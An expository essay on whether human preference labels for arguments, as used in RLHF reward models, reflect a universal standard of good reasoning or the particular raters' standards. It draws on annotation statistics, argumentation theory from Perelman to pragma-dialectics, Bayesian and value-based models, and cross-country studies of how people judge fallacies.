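# Whether human preference labels on arguments encode a universal standard or the standards of the particular raters

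## What a preference label on an argument is, and what it could be measuring

A preference label on an argument is a recorded judgment of its quality. A person reads two arguments and marks the one they think is better, or reads one argument and scores it. Researchers and companies collect these labels to test and train language models (AI systems that generate text). The labels might reflect a standard of good reasoning that every competent reasoner would recognise, or they might reflect the tastes of the few dozen people who did the rating, which a model trained on the labels would then learn.

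*Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) describes a disagreement among raters over a post from an online debate forum. The post defended a government's right to censor speech. Its writer claimed to have no freedom of speech and therefore to have to take this side, and argued that free speech is bad because "then Our Leader's beliefs could be challenged", and that nobody would need the firing squads if everyone believed what the Leader said. Three raters, all with advanced degrees in linguistics, scored the post's effectiveness, meaning its power to persuade, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave it 1, 2 and 5. The rater who gave it 5 read it as irony and thought the irony worked, while the rater who gave it 1 saw no irony.

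An argument is a claim together with reasons for it, and the claim here is that governments may censor. Each of the three scores is a preference label because scores rank arguments. A fallacy label marks a text as containing faulty reasoning and usually names the type of fault. Ng and colleagues did not ask for fallacy labels, but those could easily have split the raters in the same way. A rater who took the line about firing squads at face value might label it an appeal to force, while one who took it as satire would find nothing to label. Aggregation merges several raters' judgments into one. The three effectiveness scores average about 2.7, a score none of the raters gave.

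A reward model is a separate AI model that learns from preference labels to predict how well a text would score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its output scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it takes for granted that raters have preferences about the texts at all, that the task captures those preferences, and that merging the answers of people who disagree recovers a true signal.

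### Four things a label could carry

Survey researchers have long treated an answer as a true value plus several kinds of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, extend that approach to labels. In their model, the label that a rater gives to an item depends on five quantities:

- μ, the value of the item on the reading that people share
- δ, this rater's own stable departure from that reading
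- β, the difficulty or ambiguity of the item, whoever judges it
- ρ, the rater's general tendencies, such as strictness
- σ, passing noise, such as tiredness

If labels carry a universal standard plus random error, δ is zero for everyone. Independent errors then tend to cancel when labels are averaged. The typical error of the average falls with the square root of the number of raters, so with ten raters it is about a third of a single rater's. A stable average doesn't show that the standard is universal, because the average of any pool of people settles down as the pool grows, even if its members hold quite different standards. The average then reflects the mix of standards in that pool. If the standard is universal, panels recruited in different places should also settle on the same value.

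It also requires that raters' errors not lean in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that they did in one dataset where people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Raters who scored similar requests less consistently also gave harm scores about 13 points lower out of 100. Dropping the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

If the labels reflect a group's standard, δ is similar for people who share, for example, a profession, a country or a political outlook, and two members of the same group agree more often than two people from different groups. Adding raters from the same group makes the estimate of that group's standard more precise but gives no information about other groups' standards.

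A standard can also belong to one person. Ng and colleagues' raters disagreed about arguments on trivial topics, such as Batman versus Superman. Some marked these arguments down because they thought the topic did not deserve discussion, while others marked them up because a serious argument on a silly topic is harder to write. Both policies are coherent, and a rater who holds either one can be expected to apply it to other silly topics. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case, though its raters labelled the values behind an argument, not its quality. One rater connected the argument that a multi-party system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront" with universalism, and the other connected it with achievement and personal security.

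Evidence of stable personal differences also comes from natural language inference, where raters decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines a dataset with four raters, one of whom chose "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) analyses a second dataset, in which one of four raters chose "neutral" for 52% of the items while the other three leaned slightly towards "follows". Favouring one answer may reflect only a habit in using the options (ρ), not a different standard (δ).

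Chew and colleagues propose a test that better distinguishes hard items from differences between raters. Raters write a reason for each label, and later every rater judges, without knowing the source, whether each label and its reason hold up. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, the raters are measuring the same thing and find some cases hard. If it depends on who wrote the label and on the particular pairing of writer and judge, some raters share a way of reading that others lack. In a simpler analysis of the four-rater inference data, they measured how often labels departed from the consensus. This varied more between items than between raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale), though raters still differed. Inference questions are likely to have answers that raters can agree are correct, which may not be true of questions about how persuasive a speech is.

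A label could also reflect the wording of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 finding that people may choose option A over option B but score B higher on a numerical scale. The wording of a criterion can have a similar effect, as when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If this hypothesis is right, changing the instructions will change the results even when the arguments and raters stay the same. Chew and colleagues' model has no separate term for instructions. If every rater saw the same instructions, μ includes any effect the instructions had on all of them alike, and comparing those raters can't distinguish that effect from a shared standard.

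The table sets out what each hypothesis predicts, taken on its own, when researchers repeat a study with one thing changed.

| What the label carries | Same raters, asked again | Panel from another group | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal standard plus random error | Scores scatter, with no pattern by rater | Same average | Same average |
| Standard of a group | Group differences return | Different average | Same average |
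| Standard of one person | Each rater's departures return | Same average, if both groups contain the same mix of people | Same average |
| Effect of the wording | Same results under the same wording | Same average | Different average |

Real labels probably mix all four. Most datasets also lack the repetitions that would separate them, and report one figure for agreement instead.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

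Raw percentages of agreement are misleading because two people who answer at random will still sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both correct for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, judge ten items. Suppose the items are arguments and each observer calls every argument "convincing" or "not convincing". The table shows how many arguments received each pair of answers.

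| | Owen: convincing | Owen: not convincing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg: convincing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meg: not convincing | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

They agree on six arguments, one that both find convincing and five that neither does, so observed agreement is 0.60. Kappa compares this with the agreement expected if each rater kept to his or her own rate of saying "convincing" but answered at random. Meg's rate is 0.2 and Owen's is 0.4. By chance they would both say "convincing" with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and both say "not convincing" with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which makes 0.56 in all. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

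κ = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.09

Alpha starts from disagreement and pools the two raters. Of their twenty answers, fourteen are "not convincing" and six are "convincing". Two answers drawn at random from the twenty differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.442, whereas Meg and Owen differ on 0.4 of the arguments:

α = 1 − 0.400 / 0.442 ≈ 0.095

So agreement on six arguments out of ten is barely better than chance here. Correcting for chance matters more when one answer dominates. Artstein and Poesio, in their 2008 survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which one category covers 95% of the items. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5% of all items, so two raters who agree on 90% have done slightly worse than chance.

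Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it can weight disagreements by how far apart the ratings are. On an interval scale, it squares the difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

Agreement between raters on argument quality is usually low. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) reports an average kappa of 0.12 with ten raters per argument. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) computed alpha on 304 debate arguments that three groups had rated for overall quality. It was 0.44 among experts, 0.23 among student novices and 0.14 among crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. When they pooled the experts with the novices, alpha fell to 0.13, below the figure for either group alone. Noise alone would not readily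 produce that drop, because if both groups applied the same standard, one more carefully than the other, the pooled figure should fall between their separate ones. The drop suggests a systematic difference between the groups, although it could be only that one group marks more generously.

### Agreement and correctness

Raters may agree because they share a bias, so a high kappa would not show that they had applied a universal standard. Artstein and Poesio note that two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Similarly, ten raters with the same schooling may all admire an argument because it cites an authority they all trust. A universal standard concerns what any competent reasoner ought to accept (philosophers of argument speak of a "universal audience" of all reasonable people), but kappa measures only how much these particular raters agree.

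Recruitment can also raise the agreement statistic. In a review of 103 argument-quality datasets, Romberg and colleagues found three whose makers had excluded raters for agreeing too little with the others. More than half of the manually labelled datasets used students and researchers with a background in computational linguistics or computer science. Agreement among such raters is weak evidence about other people. Asking the same raters twice doesn't help much either because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency while measuring something other than what the researchers intended.

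Low agreement doesn't refute a universal standard either, because some of it comes from raters who are careless or have no view. One rater in Ghafouri and colleagues' data scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to attribute to any standard, personal or universal. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* used hidden test questions to catch careless raters, removed anyone who failed more than a fifth of them, and selected 600 raters who had agreed well with others on earlier tasks. Agreement was still low, with a kappa of 0.12, so gross inattention probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though the test questions only checked that raters had noticed which side an argument took.

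Raters with the same standard may also read a text differently. The two who scored the censorship post 1 and 5 for effectiveness both gave it 4 for cogency, the quality of its logic. They may well have agreed on what makes an argument effective but interpreted the post differently. Raters with the same standard will also split over two arguments that are almost equally good.

The experts had devised the quality criteria themselves, yet their agreement was modest. Romberg and colleagues take this as a clear sign that argument quality is significantly subjective. They also say they did not separate legitimate differences from mistakes, so an alpha of 0.44 could reflect either.

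### Why it matters for training

A reward model is trained only on the text and the label, so it learns whatever regularity connects the two. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, raters considered whether they would recommend that a friend use an argument in a speech. Ng and colleagues report that, on a sample of 100 of these arguments, the labels correlated most strongly with effectiveness, and less strongly with cogency. A language model trained to score highly on such labels would mainly learn to persuade people like the raters.

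In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models, some with extra training for persuasion, on 707 political issues. They ran three experiments with 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Where training and prompting made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The researchers trained for persuasion on purpose, but a developer who trains on labels of "argument quality" may be doing something close to it unknowingly if the raters were judging persuasiveness.

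## Universal and audience-relative standards in the theory of argument

Labels of "argument quality" may teach a language model to persuade people like the raters. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether a good argument must do more than persuade its audience. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca put this question at the centre of modern argumentation theory in *The New Rhetoric*, first published in French in 1958. They held that argument aims at "adherence", an audience's agreement with a claim, and is therefore "in its entirety, relative to the audience to be influenced". Near the end of the book, they ask whether a strong argument is "an effective argument which gains the adherence of the audience" or "a valid argument, which ought to gain it". Tindale (2006), in *Perelman, Informal Logic and the Historicity of Reason*, takes this to be the crucial question for logicians who read the book.

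Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca hold that what people normally accept and what they ought to accept both depend on some audience whose reactions set the standard, so they don't choose between the two answers. The difficulty is deciding which audience that should be.

Existing labels don't settle whether raters apply a universal standard or their own. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues compared crowd and expert judgments of 736 pairs of debate-forum arguments. Crowd workers had chosen the more convincing argument in each pair. Three experts had separately scored the same arguments on 15 dimensions drawn from argumentation theory, including cogency (whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient) and effectiveness (persuasive power). The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher the more often two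 measures put a pair in the same order. Tau was 0.59 for both cogency and effectiveness. Perhaps people are mostly persuaded by cogent arguments, or perhaps the experts couldn't score the two dimensions independently. Wachsmuth and colleagues did find some dimensions hard to separate in practice.

### Particular and universal audiences

A particular audience is a specific group, such as a jury or the members of a trade union. A speaker who urges the union to strike can take for granted whatever its members already believe about their employer. To win over outsiders as well, the speaker would need premises that outsiders could accept. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca call an argument "persuasive" if it claims validity only for a particular audience, and "convincing" if it presumes to gain the agreement of every rational being. All rational beings make up the universal audience.

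Nobody can poll the universal audience, because its agreement is "a matter, not of fact, but of right", according to a passage quoted in *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002). Philosophers, for example, know that few people will read their books, but they think that everyone who understood their reasons would have to accept their conclusions. According to seminar notes on the treatise from McMaster University, the distinction between persuading and convincing concerns what the speaker aspires to, not whether the argument is valid. A speaker can therefore address a bad argument to the universal audience as easily as a good one.

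Each speaker has to imagine the universal audience from what he or she knows of other people, while trying to look past their disagreements. One objection is that arguers will imagine an audience much like themselves. According to the McMaster notes, a speaker who meets dissenters may disqualify them as unreasonable or, if there are too many, appeal to an elite audience instead. A speaker who can always do this never has to admit that an argument has failed. The same problem would arise if a researcher told raters to judge as "any reasonable person" would. Each rater would have to decide what a reasonable person is like, and the instruction alone would not stop them from imagining someone with their own schooling and politics.

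De Velasco (2005), in *Rethinking Perelman's universal audience*, accepts much of this. He thinks the universal audience is more useful for political criticism than for practical reasoning, because critics can use it to study how people construct and circulate claims to speak for everyone.

*Perelman's Universal Audience* summarises a dilemma posed by the philosopher James Crosswhite. If the universal audience has no particular beliefs, it is too empty to judge anything, but if it has some, they may be the beliefs of one culture. Crosswhite thinks Perelman escapes the dilemma by making the audience's agreement a matter of right. The paper objects that this creates a political problem, since only educated people can follow a complex argument, so an audience that is universal by right may in fact be a small elite.

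The proposed solution gives the universal audience two roles. People invoke it to support a norm, and they also invoke it, as the conscience of any ordinary person, when a norm has gone wrong. The example is an open letter to Jack Straw, then the British Home Secretary, from a Chilean whom Augusto Pinochet's government had tortured. The Law Lords had ruled that Pinochet could not face trial in Britain for torture committed before 1988, when British law first covered torture abroad. The law is meant to be one that all reasonable people would accept. The writer, whom it fails to protect, concedes the point about the date ("It was before 1988, yes, but it was pure horror") and appeals to what anyone would feel about the suffering.

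This answers part of the objection. An arguer's picture of reasonable people can be wrong, and the people it leaves out can correct it, but only if someone listens to them. The arguer can still call them unreasonable.

### Precedent and rival arguments

Tindale replies to the charge of relativism with what Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca call the rule of justice, which requires people to treat similar cases alike. Applied to arguments, it means that whatever could convince people in one situation should also appear convincing in similar ones. Tindale illustrates this with the red herring, the fault of shifting a discussion to something irrelevant. A critic might complain that a speaker's opening pleasantries are a diversion, but the complaint fails if audiences have usually treated such openings as a proper part of a speech. The critic can still say that the custom is bad, but has to give reasons,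 because on this view only departures from precedent need justification.

Audiences therefore can't accept whatever they like. They belong to communities of reasoners with standards their individual members did not choose, and an arguer who shares those standards can hold an audience to them. This is a good reply to critics such as Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who thought *The New Rhetoric* made reasonableness relative to individual arguers.

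It is a weaker reply to worries about relativity between communities. A court that had always given less weight to women's testimony would follow precedent by doing so again. Tindale allows people to challenge the standards they inherit. He compares changes in these standards to changes in science, where, according to Thomas Kuhn, a community of specialists is the only judge of progress. On Tindale's view, standards can improve, but people always judge the improvement by some community's standards.

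Scott (2024), in *What Makes an Argument Strong?*, reads the rule of justice differently, noting that Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca introduce it as a hypothesis about how people in fact tell strong arguments from weak ones. The rule also can't be applied until people agree on which cases are similar, and lawyers, historians and chemists each have their own ways of deciding that. Scott uses reasonableness only to decide which arguments to consider, and holds that the strongest of these is the one that resists objections better than its competitors. He calls this position contrastivism, because it makes an argument's strength relative to rival arguments on the same question.

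Contrastivism reduces the role of the audience's tastes, since an audience that likes an argument may still have no answer to an objection. It still needs an audience, because someone has to judge whether a reply meets an objection. Scott acknowledges that it is also hard to tell when people have considered all the relevant alternatives, and who has the authority to declare that they have. Perelman stressed the importance of institutions on this point.

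A preference label between two arguments is a very limited comparison of this kind, because each argument is compared with only one other, and both may fail against the best objection.

### Acceptance and acceptability

Govier (2018) distinguishes acceptance from acceptability in *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, a chapter first written in 1985, and most of this debate depends on that distinction. Acceptance means that an audience does believe a premise or find an argument convincing, while acceptability is normative and concerns what the audience ought rationally to accept. A premise may be acceptable to one audience and not to another because they know different things. Some arguments about medicine that are not cogent now would be cogent in a society that believed germs cannot cause disease. It doesn't follow that an argument is cogent whenever people think it is.

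Govier gives the example of a lecture on war and religion. A man in the audience asked how the lecturer's account applied to nuclear weapons. The lecturer, who was eminent and at ease, answered that they differ from conventional weapons only in degree, because the dead don't care which kind killed them. The audience seemed satisfied, but Govier argues that the answer was a bad argument by their own standards, because they would agree on reflection that the dead have no opinions anyone can consult, and that comparing the weapons requires counting the victims and considering the effects on the environment. A similar group of adults later found the argument unconvincing, and the lecturer admitted to Govier that he had no satisfactory view of nuclear weapons.

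The example shows how a rater could record acceptance when researchers wanted acceptability. A rater in that hall might have scored the answer highly because of the lecturer's manner, or because there was no time to think. Giving raters more time and removing the speaker's name would bring their judgments closer to what they would say on reflection. Datasets don't always separate acceptance from acceptability. In the scheme that Wachsmuth and colleagues used, "local acceptability" means that the premises are worthy of belief, which is acceptability in Govier's sense, but "global acceptability" means that the audience accepts the use of the argument.

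Govier does not think that the universal audience can serve as a standard if taken literally. No argument is intelligible to all adults at all times, because every argument uses some language and assumes some background. She recommends the idea as an aid for writers who want to reach more people, since imagining distant readers may prompt them to explain what they would otherwise take for granted.

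### Theories that put reasons or rules first

According to the epistemic theory of argument, an argument is good if it gives reason to believe its conclusion, whether or not it persuades anyone. The theory is based on the idea that people argue partly to find out what to believe. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel. The strongest case for it is that it explains how people can be wrong to be persuaded. A jury that convicts because the prosecutor is charming has made an error about the evidence, and that error is hard to explain if good arguments are simply persuasive ones.

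The epistemic theory can still take account of the audience. On Richard Feldman's version, an argument is good for a person, roughly, if that person is justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion, and has no further evidence that undermines the argument. The argument that the butler fired the gun because his fingerprints are on it may be good for the detective who matched the prints, but poor for a neighbour who heard about them from an anonymous caller. Christoph Lumer treats arguments as tools for leading an addressee to a justified belief through steps that the addressee can check, so a valid proof that only one specialist can follow is of little use to anyone else.

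A critic can ask where the standard for a "reason to believe" comes from. Epistemologists disagree about justification, and Perelman would have expected any list of good reasons to reflect the community that drew it up. Defenders of such a standard can answer that disagreement about it doesn't show that there is none.

In informal logic, which developed to assess everyday arguments, Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed that a cogent argument needs acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Wachsmuth and colleagues take their definition of cogency from them. Johnson later added that an arguer must also deal with the standard objections. This partly resembles Scott's view that strong arguments resist objections, although Johnson's requirement applies whether or not anyone in the audience raises them.

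Johnson objects to the audience-based approach on practical grounds. *Where Is Visual Argument?* (2014) reports his view that advising speakers to adapt to their audience is "either mundane or unrealistic", because arguers often can't know who their audience is. A newspaper columnist, for example, has thousands of readers with unknown and conflicting views and can't talk to any of them. Govier raised the same problem in later work and preferred to ask whether a premise is common knowledge, or rests on reliable testimony or authority.

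Tindale replies that these criteria depend on the audience after all, since one can always ask whose common knowledge is meant. This seems partly right. What counts as common knowledge depends on the community, but the requirement that people have reason to accept the premises could still be the same everywhere.

Tindale describes Govier's distinction between direct evaluation, in which someone judges an argument as a person it addresses, and indirect evaluation, in which someone judges whether other people should have been persuaded. A rater who reads a debate-forum post about school uniforms could do either. For example, a rater who is a parent might find the post useless for deciding about her own children, yet think it should have persuaded the head teacher it was written for.

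Pragma-dialectics, the theory of van Eemeren and Grootendorst, treats argument as a procedure for resolving a difference of opinion on its merits. Under its rules, for example, neither party may stop the other from putting forward a view, and anyone who puts one forward must defend it on request. A rule must help people resolve their disagreement (problem validity) and be acceptable to the parties (conventional validity). Proponents of the theory have investigated conventional validity by asking ordinary people how reasonable various discussion moves are.

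The combination is attractive because each test covers a weakness in the other. Two parties might agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, but a coin toss doesn't test their reasons, so the rule lacks problem validity. A well-designed rule also won't settle their dispute if one side rejects it.

Biro and Siegel object that a discussion can follow all the rules and still end in an unjustified belief. Two business partners who both trust astrology might disagree about when to launch a product, reason correctly from their horoscopes and settle on a Tuesday. They have resolved their disagreement, but neither has any reason to prefer Tuesday. Pragma-dialecticians can reply that the outcome binds only those two people and stays open to criticism, so a third person who doubts astrology can start a new discussion. The reply is reasonable, but those who make it concede that agreement between the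 parties is not enough to justify a conclusion.

### Three kinds of relativity

These theories often seem further apart than they are because "relative to an audience" can mean three different things.

**Relativity in acceptance** means that different arguments convince different people. Everyone agrees that this happens. It is compatible with a universal standard, just as a sum has one correct answer even when people give different ones.

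**Relativity in starting points** means that people reason from different premises because they have different evidence or background beliefs. Feldman's detective and neighbour differ in this way, and so do Govier's two societies with different theories of disease. The same argument may give a good reason to one person but not to another. A universal standard also allows for this, because the rule that people should follow their evidence can apply to everyone even when their evidence differs.

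**Relativity in norms** means that two people with the same evidence could be bound by different standards for what follows from it, with neither making a mistake. This rules out a universal standard, which by definition holds for every competent reasoner.

It can be hard to tell whether raters differ in their norms or only in their starting points. Suppose one rater accepts a claim about a village's history because an elder vouches for it, and another does not. If the first rater believes that elders usually remember the village's history correctly, the two may share a norm of trusting reliable witnesses and disagree only about who is reliable. Evidence about the accuracy of elders' memories should then bring them closer to agreement. If the first rater would defer to the elder even after accepting that elders are no more accurate than anyone else, the raters seem to differ in their norms.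 Even then, a defender of a universal standard can say that one of them is wrong, because labels can show that people apply different norms but not that each norm is correct for the people who apply it.

Groups of raters, such as panels from two countries, may give the same arguments different average scores because they have different norms, or because they have the same norms but different beliefs about the world. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the raters believed beforehand or give them the same background information.

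Govier's own position is a borderline case. Much of what she says about audiences concerns starting points, such as her observation that begging the question depends on what an audience already believes. But she also defines an argument as cogent for an audience if its premises are acceptable and sufficient by standards that audience would consider relevant on reflection. This definition is universal if reflection would lead every audience to the same standards; otherwise, it makes cogency relative to norms. Carl Wellman, whom Govier discusses, comes closer to universality because he counts an argument as valid if it would ultimately persuade anyone who thinks in the normal way, though he leaves open who decides what is normal.

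Siegel argues that relativism about justification defeats itself. He says a relativist who claims to have good reasons for relativism must be appealing to reasons that don't depend on any framework, and relativists deny that such reasons exist. Govier answers that Siegel has built his conclusion into the definition of a good reason. She is content to say that her arguments are cogent for the philosophers and linguists she wrote for, and sees no paradox in that. Her answer defeats this version of the objection, but it doesn't give an outsider any reason to adopt her view. Siegel would probably say that the point of arguing is to give reasons to people who don't yet agree.

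### Bayesian argument strength

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford measure the strength of an argument with probability theory. On their account, a reader starts with a degree of belief in a claim, called the prior, and an argument supplies evidence that changes it. The likelihood ratio measures the force of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

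new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Logic textbooks often treat "there is no evidence against it" as a fallacy, but Hahn and Oaksford argue that such arguments can be weak or strong, depending on the probabilities. For example, someone might argue that a drug is safe because a trial found no side effects. If the trial would always find nothing when the drug is safe, and would miss a real side effect a quarter of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.25 = 4.

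Two readers agree about all this but have different priors. Ann, who has seen similar drugs fail, puts the probability that the drug is safe at 0.2, so her odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. After she reads the argument, her odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 0.50. Ben starts at 0.7, so his odds go from 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33 to about 9.33, or a probability of about 0.90. If both call an argument convincing when it leaves them at least 75% sure of its conclusion, Ben will call this one convincing and Ann won't. They disagree only because their priors differ, since both used the same rule and gave the argument the same force.

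Priors can also reverse a comparison between two arguments. Suppose Ann and Ben read a second argument, that the drug is unsafe because a closely related drug caused harm, and both give it a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of "unsafe". The table shows how strongly each would believe each conclusion after reading only the argument for it, with the change from their prior in brackets.

| Reader | "The drug is safe" | "The drug is unsafe" |
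|---|---|---|
| Ann (prior for "safe" 0.2) | 0.50 (+0.30) | 0.94 (+0.14) |
| Ben (prior for "safe" 0.7) | 0.90 (+0.20) | 0.63 (+0.33) |

If raters choose the argument that leaves them more confident of its conclusion, Ann will choose the argument that the drug is unsafe and Ben will choose the argument that it is safe. If they choose the argument that changed their mind more, each will choose the other argument. If they compare likelihood ratios, both will rate the arguments equally. A preference label between arguments on opposite sides of a question may therefore reflect what the rater already believed, even if the rater reasons perfectly.

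Arguments for the same conclusion don't raise this problem as long as readers agree on the likelihood ratios. An argument with a ratio of 4 will leave both Ann and Ben more confident than one with a ratio of 2, and will change both their minds more. So researchers can remove one source of disagreement between raters who share a norm by comparing only arguments on the same side. But readers often disagree about likelihood ratios too. Someone who thinks the drug's manufacturer hid bad results would give the trial a ratio close to 1, which is again a difference in background beliefs, not in norms.

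Shared evidence tends to bring such readers together. After five independent arguments, each with a ratio of 4, Ann's probability would be about 0.996 and Ben's about 0.9996. The Bayesian account is therefore a fairly clear example of a universal norm under which different people reach different verdicts for a while.

An epistemic theorist might object that Bayes' rule is too weak a norm because it doesn't determine which priors are reasonable. A reader who starts almost certain that all drug companies lie can reject a very good argument without violating the rule. If there are no further norms for priors, two people could disagree about nearly everything and both be rational. Bayesians disagree about whether such norms exist. If they do exist, the case for a universal standard is stronger.

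### Value-based argumentation frameworks

People can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon built a formal model of such cases, drawing on Perelman's idea of an audience. His model, a value-based argumentation framework, contains a set of arguments, a record of which arguments attack which, and a value that each argument promotes, such as safety or freedom. An audience is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

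For each audience, the accepted arguments form the largest set that meets two conditions. No member successfully attacks another, and whenever an outside argument successfully attacks a member, some member successfully attacks that argument. There can be more than one such set if attacks run in a circle, but the example below has no circles. An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if at least one does.

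Suppose residents are discussing a proposal to close a street to cars. One argues that the council should close it because children would be safer. Another objects that the closure would ruin the shops on the street. The first argument promotes safety, and the objection promotes livelihoods. The objection attacks the argument for closure, and nothing attacks the objection.

| Audience | Does the attack succeed? | Accepted |
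|---|---|---|
| Ranks safety above livelihoods | No | Both arguments |
| Ranks livelihoods above safety | Yes | Only the objection |

People who put safety first accept the objection that the shops would suffer but still favour the closure, while those who put livelihoods first reject the argument for closure. The objection is objectively acceptable because both audiences accept it, whereas the argument for closure is only subjectively acceptable because just one of them does.

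Now suppose the objection is that the closure would send traffic past a primary school. This objection promotes safety, as does the argument for closure, so neither audience can rank the value of one above the value of the other. The attack therefore succeeds for both audiences, and neither accepts the argument for closure. In this model, an audience's ranking decides only conflicts between different values, so audiences can't accept whatever they please. Bench-Capon can deal with factual objections in a similar way by treating truth as a value that every reasonable audience ranks first.

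Acceptance by all audiences in this model is more precise than acceptance by Perelman's universal audience, because it means acceptance under every possible ranking of the values and doesn't require anyone to imagine a reasonable person. But an analyst still has to decide which arguments to include, which attack which, and what value each promotes. A shopkeeper might say that the objection about the shops is also about safety, since empty streets attract crime. Classifying it that way would change which audiences accept the closure, so the analyst's own outlook can still affect the result.

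In the model, the rules for working out what is accepted are the same for everyone, and only the rankings of values vary. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca listed values and their hierarchies among the starting points of argument, and on that reading the model makes starting points relative to the audience. But a ranking of values could also be seen as a standard for what counts as a good reason, in which case the model makes norms relative. Which description is better depends on whether rankings can be right or wrong, a question for moral philosophy that the model does not settle.

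In practice, evidence is probably less able to settle disagreements about how to rank values than disagreements that come from different priors. More trials of the drug would bring Ann and Ben to agree, but two residents who agree about the effects of closing the street and care about them differently could still disagree after any number of studies of traffic and shop takings. If ten careful raters judge the argument for the closure and six of them put safety first, the majority label will be that the argument holds. If only four of the ten do, the majority label will be that it fails, even if nobody on either panel has made a mistake.

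## Whether different groups of people judge arguments alike

Published experiments on how often different groups of people judge arguments differently seem to conflict. Teenagers in five countries ranked the reasonableness of personal attacks in much the same order, but Dutch and French students responded differently to the same expert evidence. The results conflict partly because the researchers who found agreement mostly studied what people consider reasonable, while those who found disagreement mostly studied what persuades them.

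### Personal attacks in five countries

*Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009) reports more than ten years of experiments on whether people with no training in argument accept the rules of pragma-dialectics. Participants read short dialogues in which one speaker puts forward a view and another replies, then rated the reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). The researchers deliberately left "reasonable" undefined.

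The comparison between countries used three kinds of personal attack. A direct attack calls the opponent stupid or dishonest, for example. An indirect attack suggests that the opponent holds the view out of self-interest. A tu quoque ("you too") reply points out that the opponent's own words or conduct don't fit the view. The 48 dialogues included 12 with each kind of attack and 12 with a sound reply. The researchers adapted them to each country, so a Dutch conversation about adding an egg to meatballs became a Spanish one about putting more chorizo in the lentils. Participants were 15 to 19 years old.

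| Country (participants) | Direct attack | Indirect attack | Tu quoque | Sound reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (92) | 2.91 | 3.90 | 4.45 | 5.29 |
| England (60) | 3.32 | 4.13 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| Germany (41) | 2.99 | 3.52 | 3.93 | 4.88 |
| Spain (47) | 3.51 | 4.23 | 4.49 | 4.93 |
| Indonesia (50) | 3.21 | 3.75 | 4.53 | 5.10 |

On average, participants in every country condemned the direct attack and accepted the sound replies. The average rating for tu quoque was above the scale's midpoint of 4 everywhere except Germany, and the Spanish teenagers did not rate it significantly below a sound reply. Outside the Netherlands, the reported effect size for the gap between direct attacks and sound replies ranged from 0.16 in Spain to 0.32 in England, but for tu quoque it was never above 0.09. Small differences between countries are weak evidence, since a second Spanish sample of 30 rated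 the direct attack 3.01, compared with 3.51 in the first.

The foreign comparisons cover only personal attacks. In the Netherlands, participants also condemned threats of physical violence (2.04), shifting the burden of proof (2.37) and appeals to popularity (2.77). Reductio ad absurdum is a sound form of argument that refutes a claim by showing that it leads to an absurd result, but they gave it only 4.39, not much more than the 3.92 they gave a fallacy that imitates it. Even when most people share a norm, they can therefore still undervalue a good argument.

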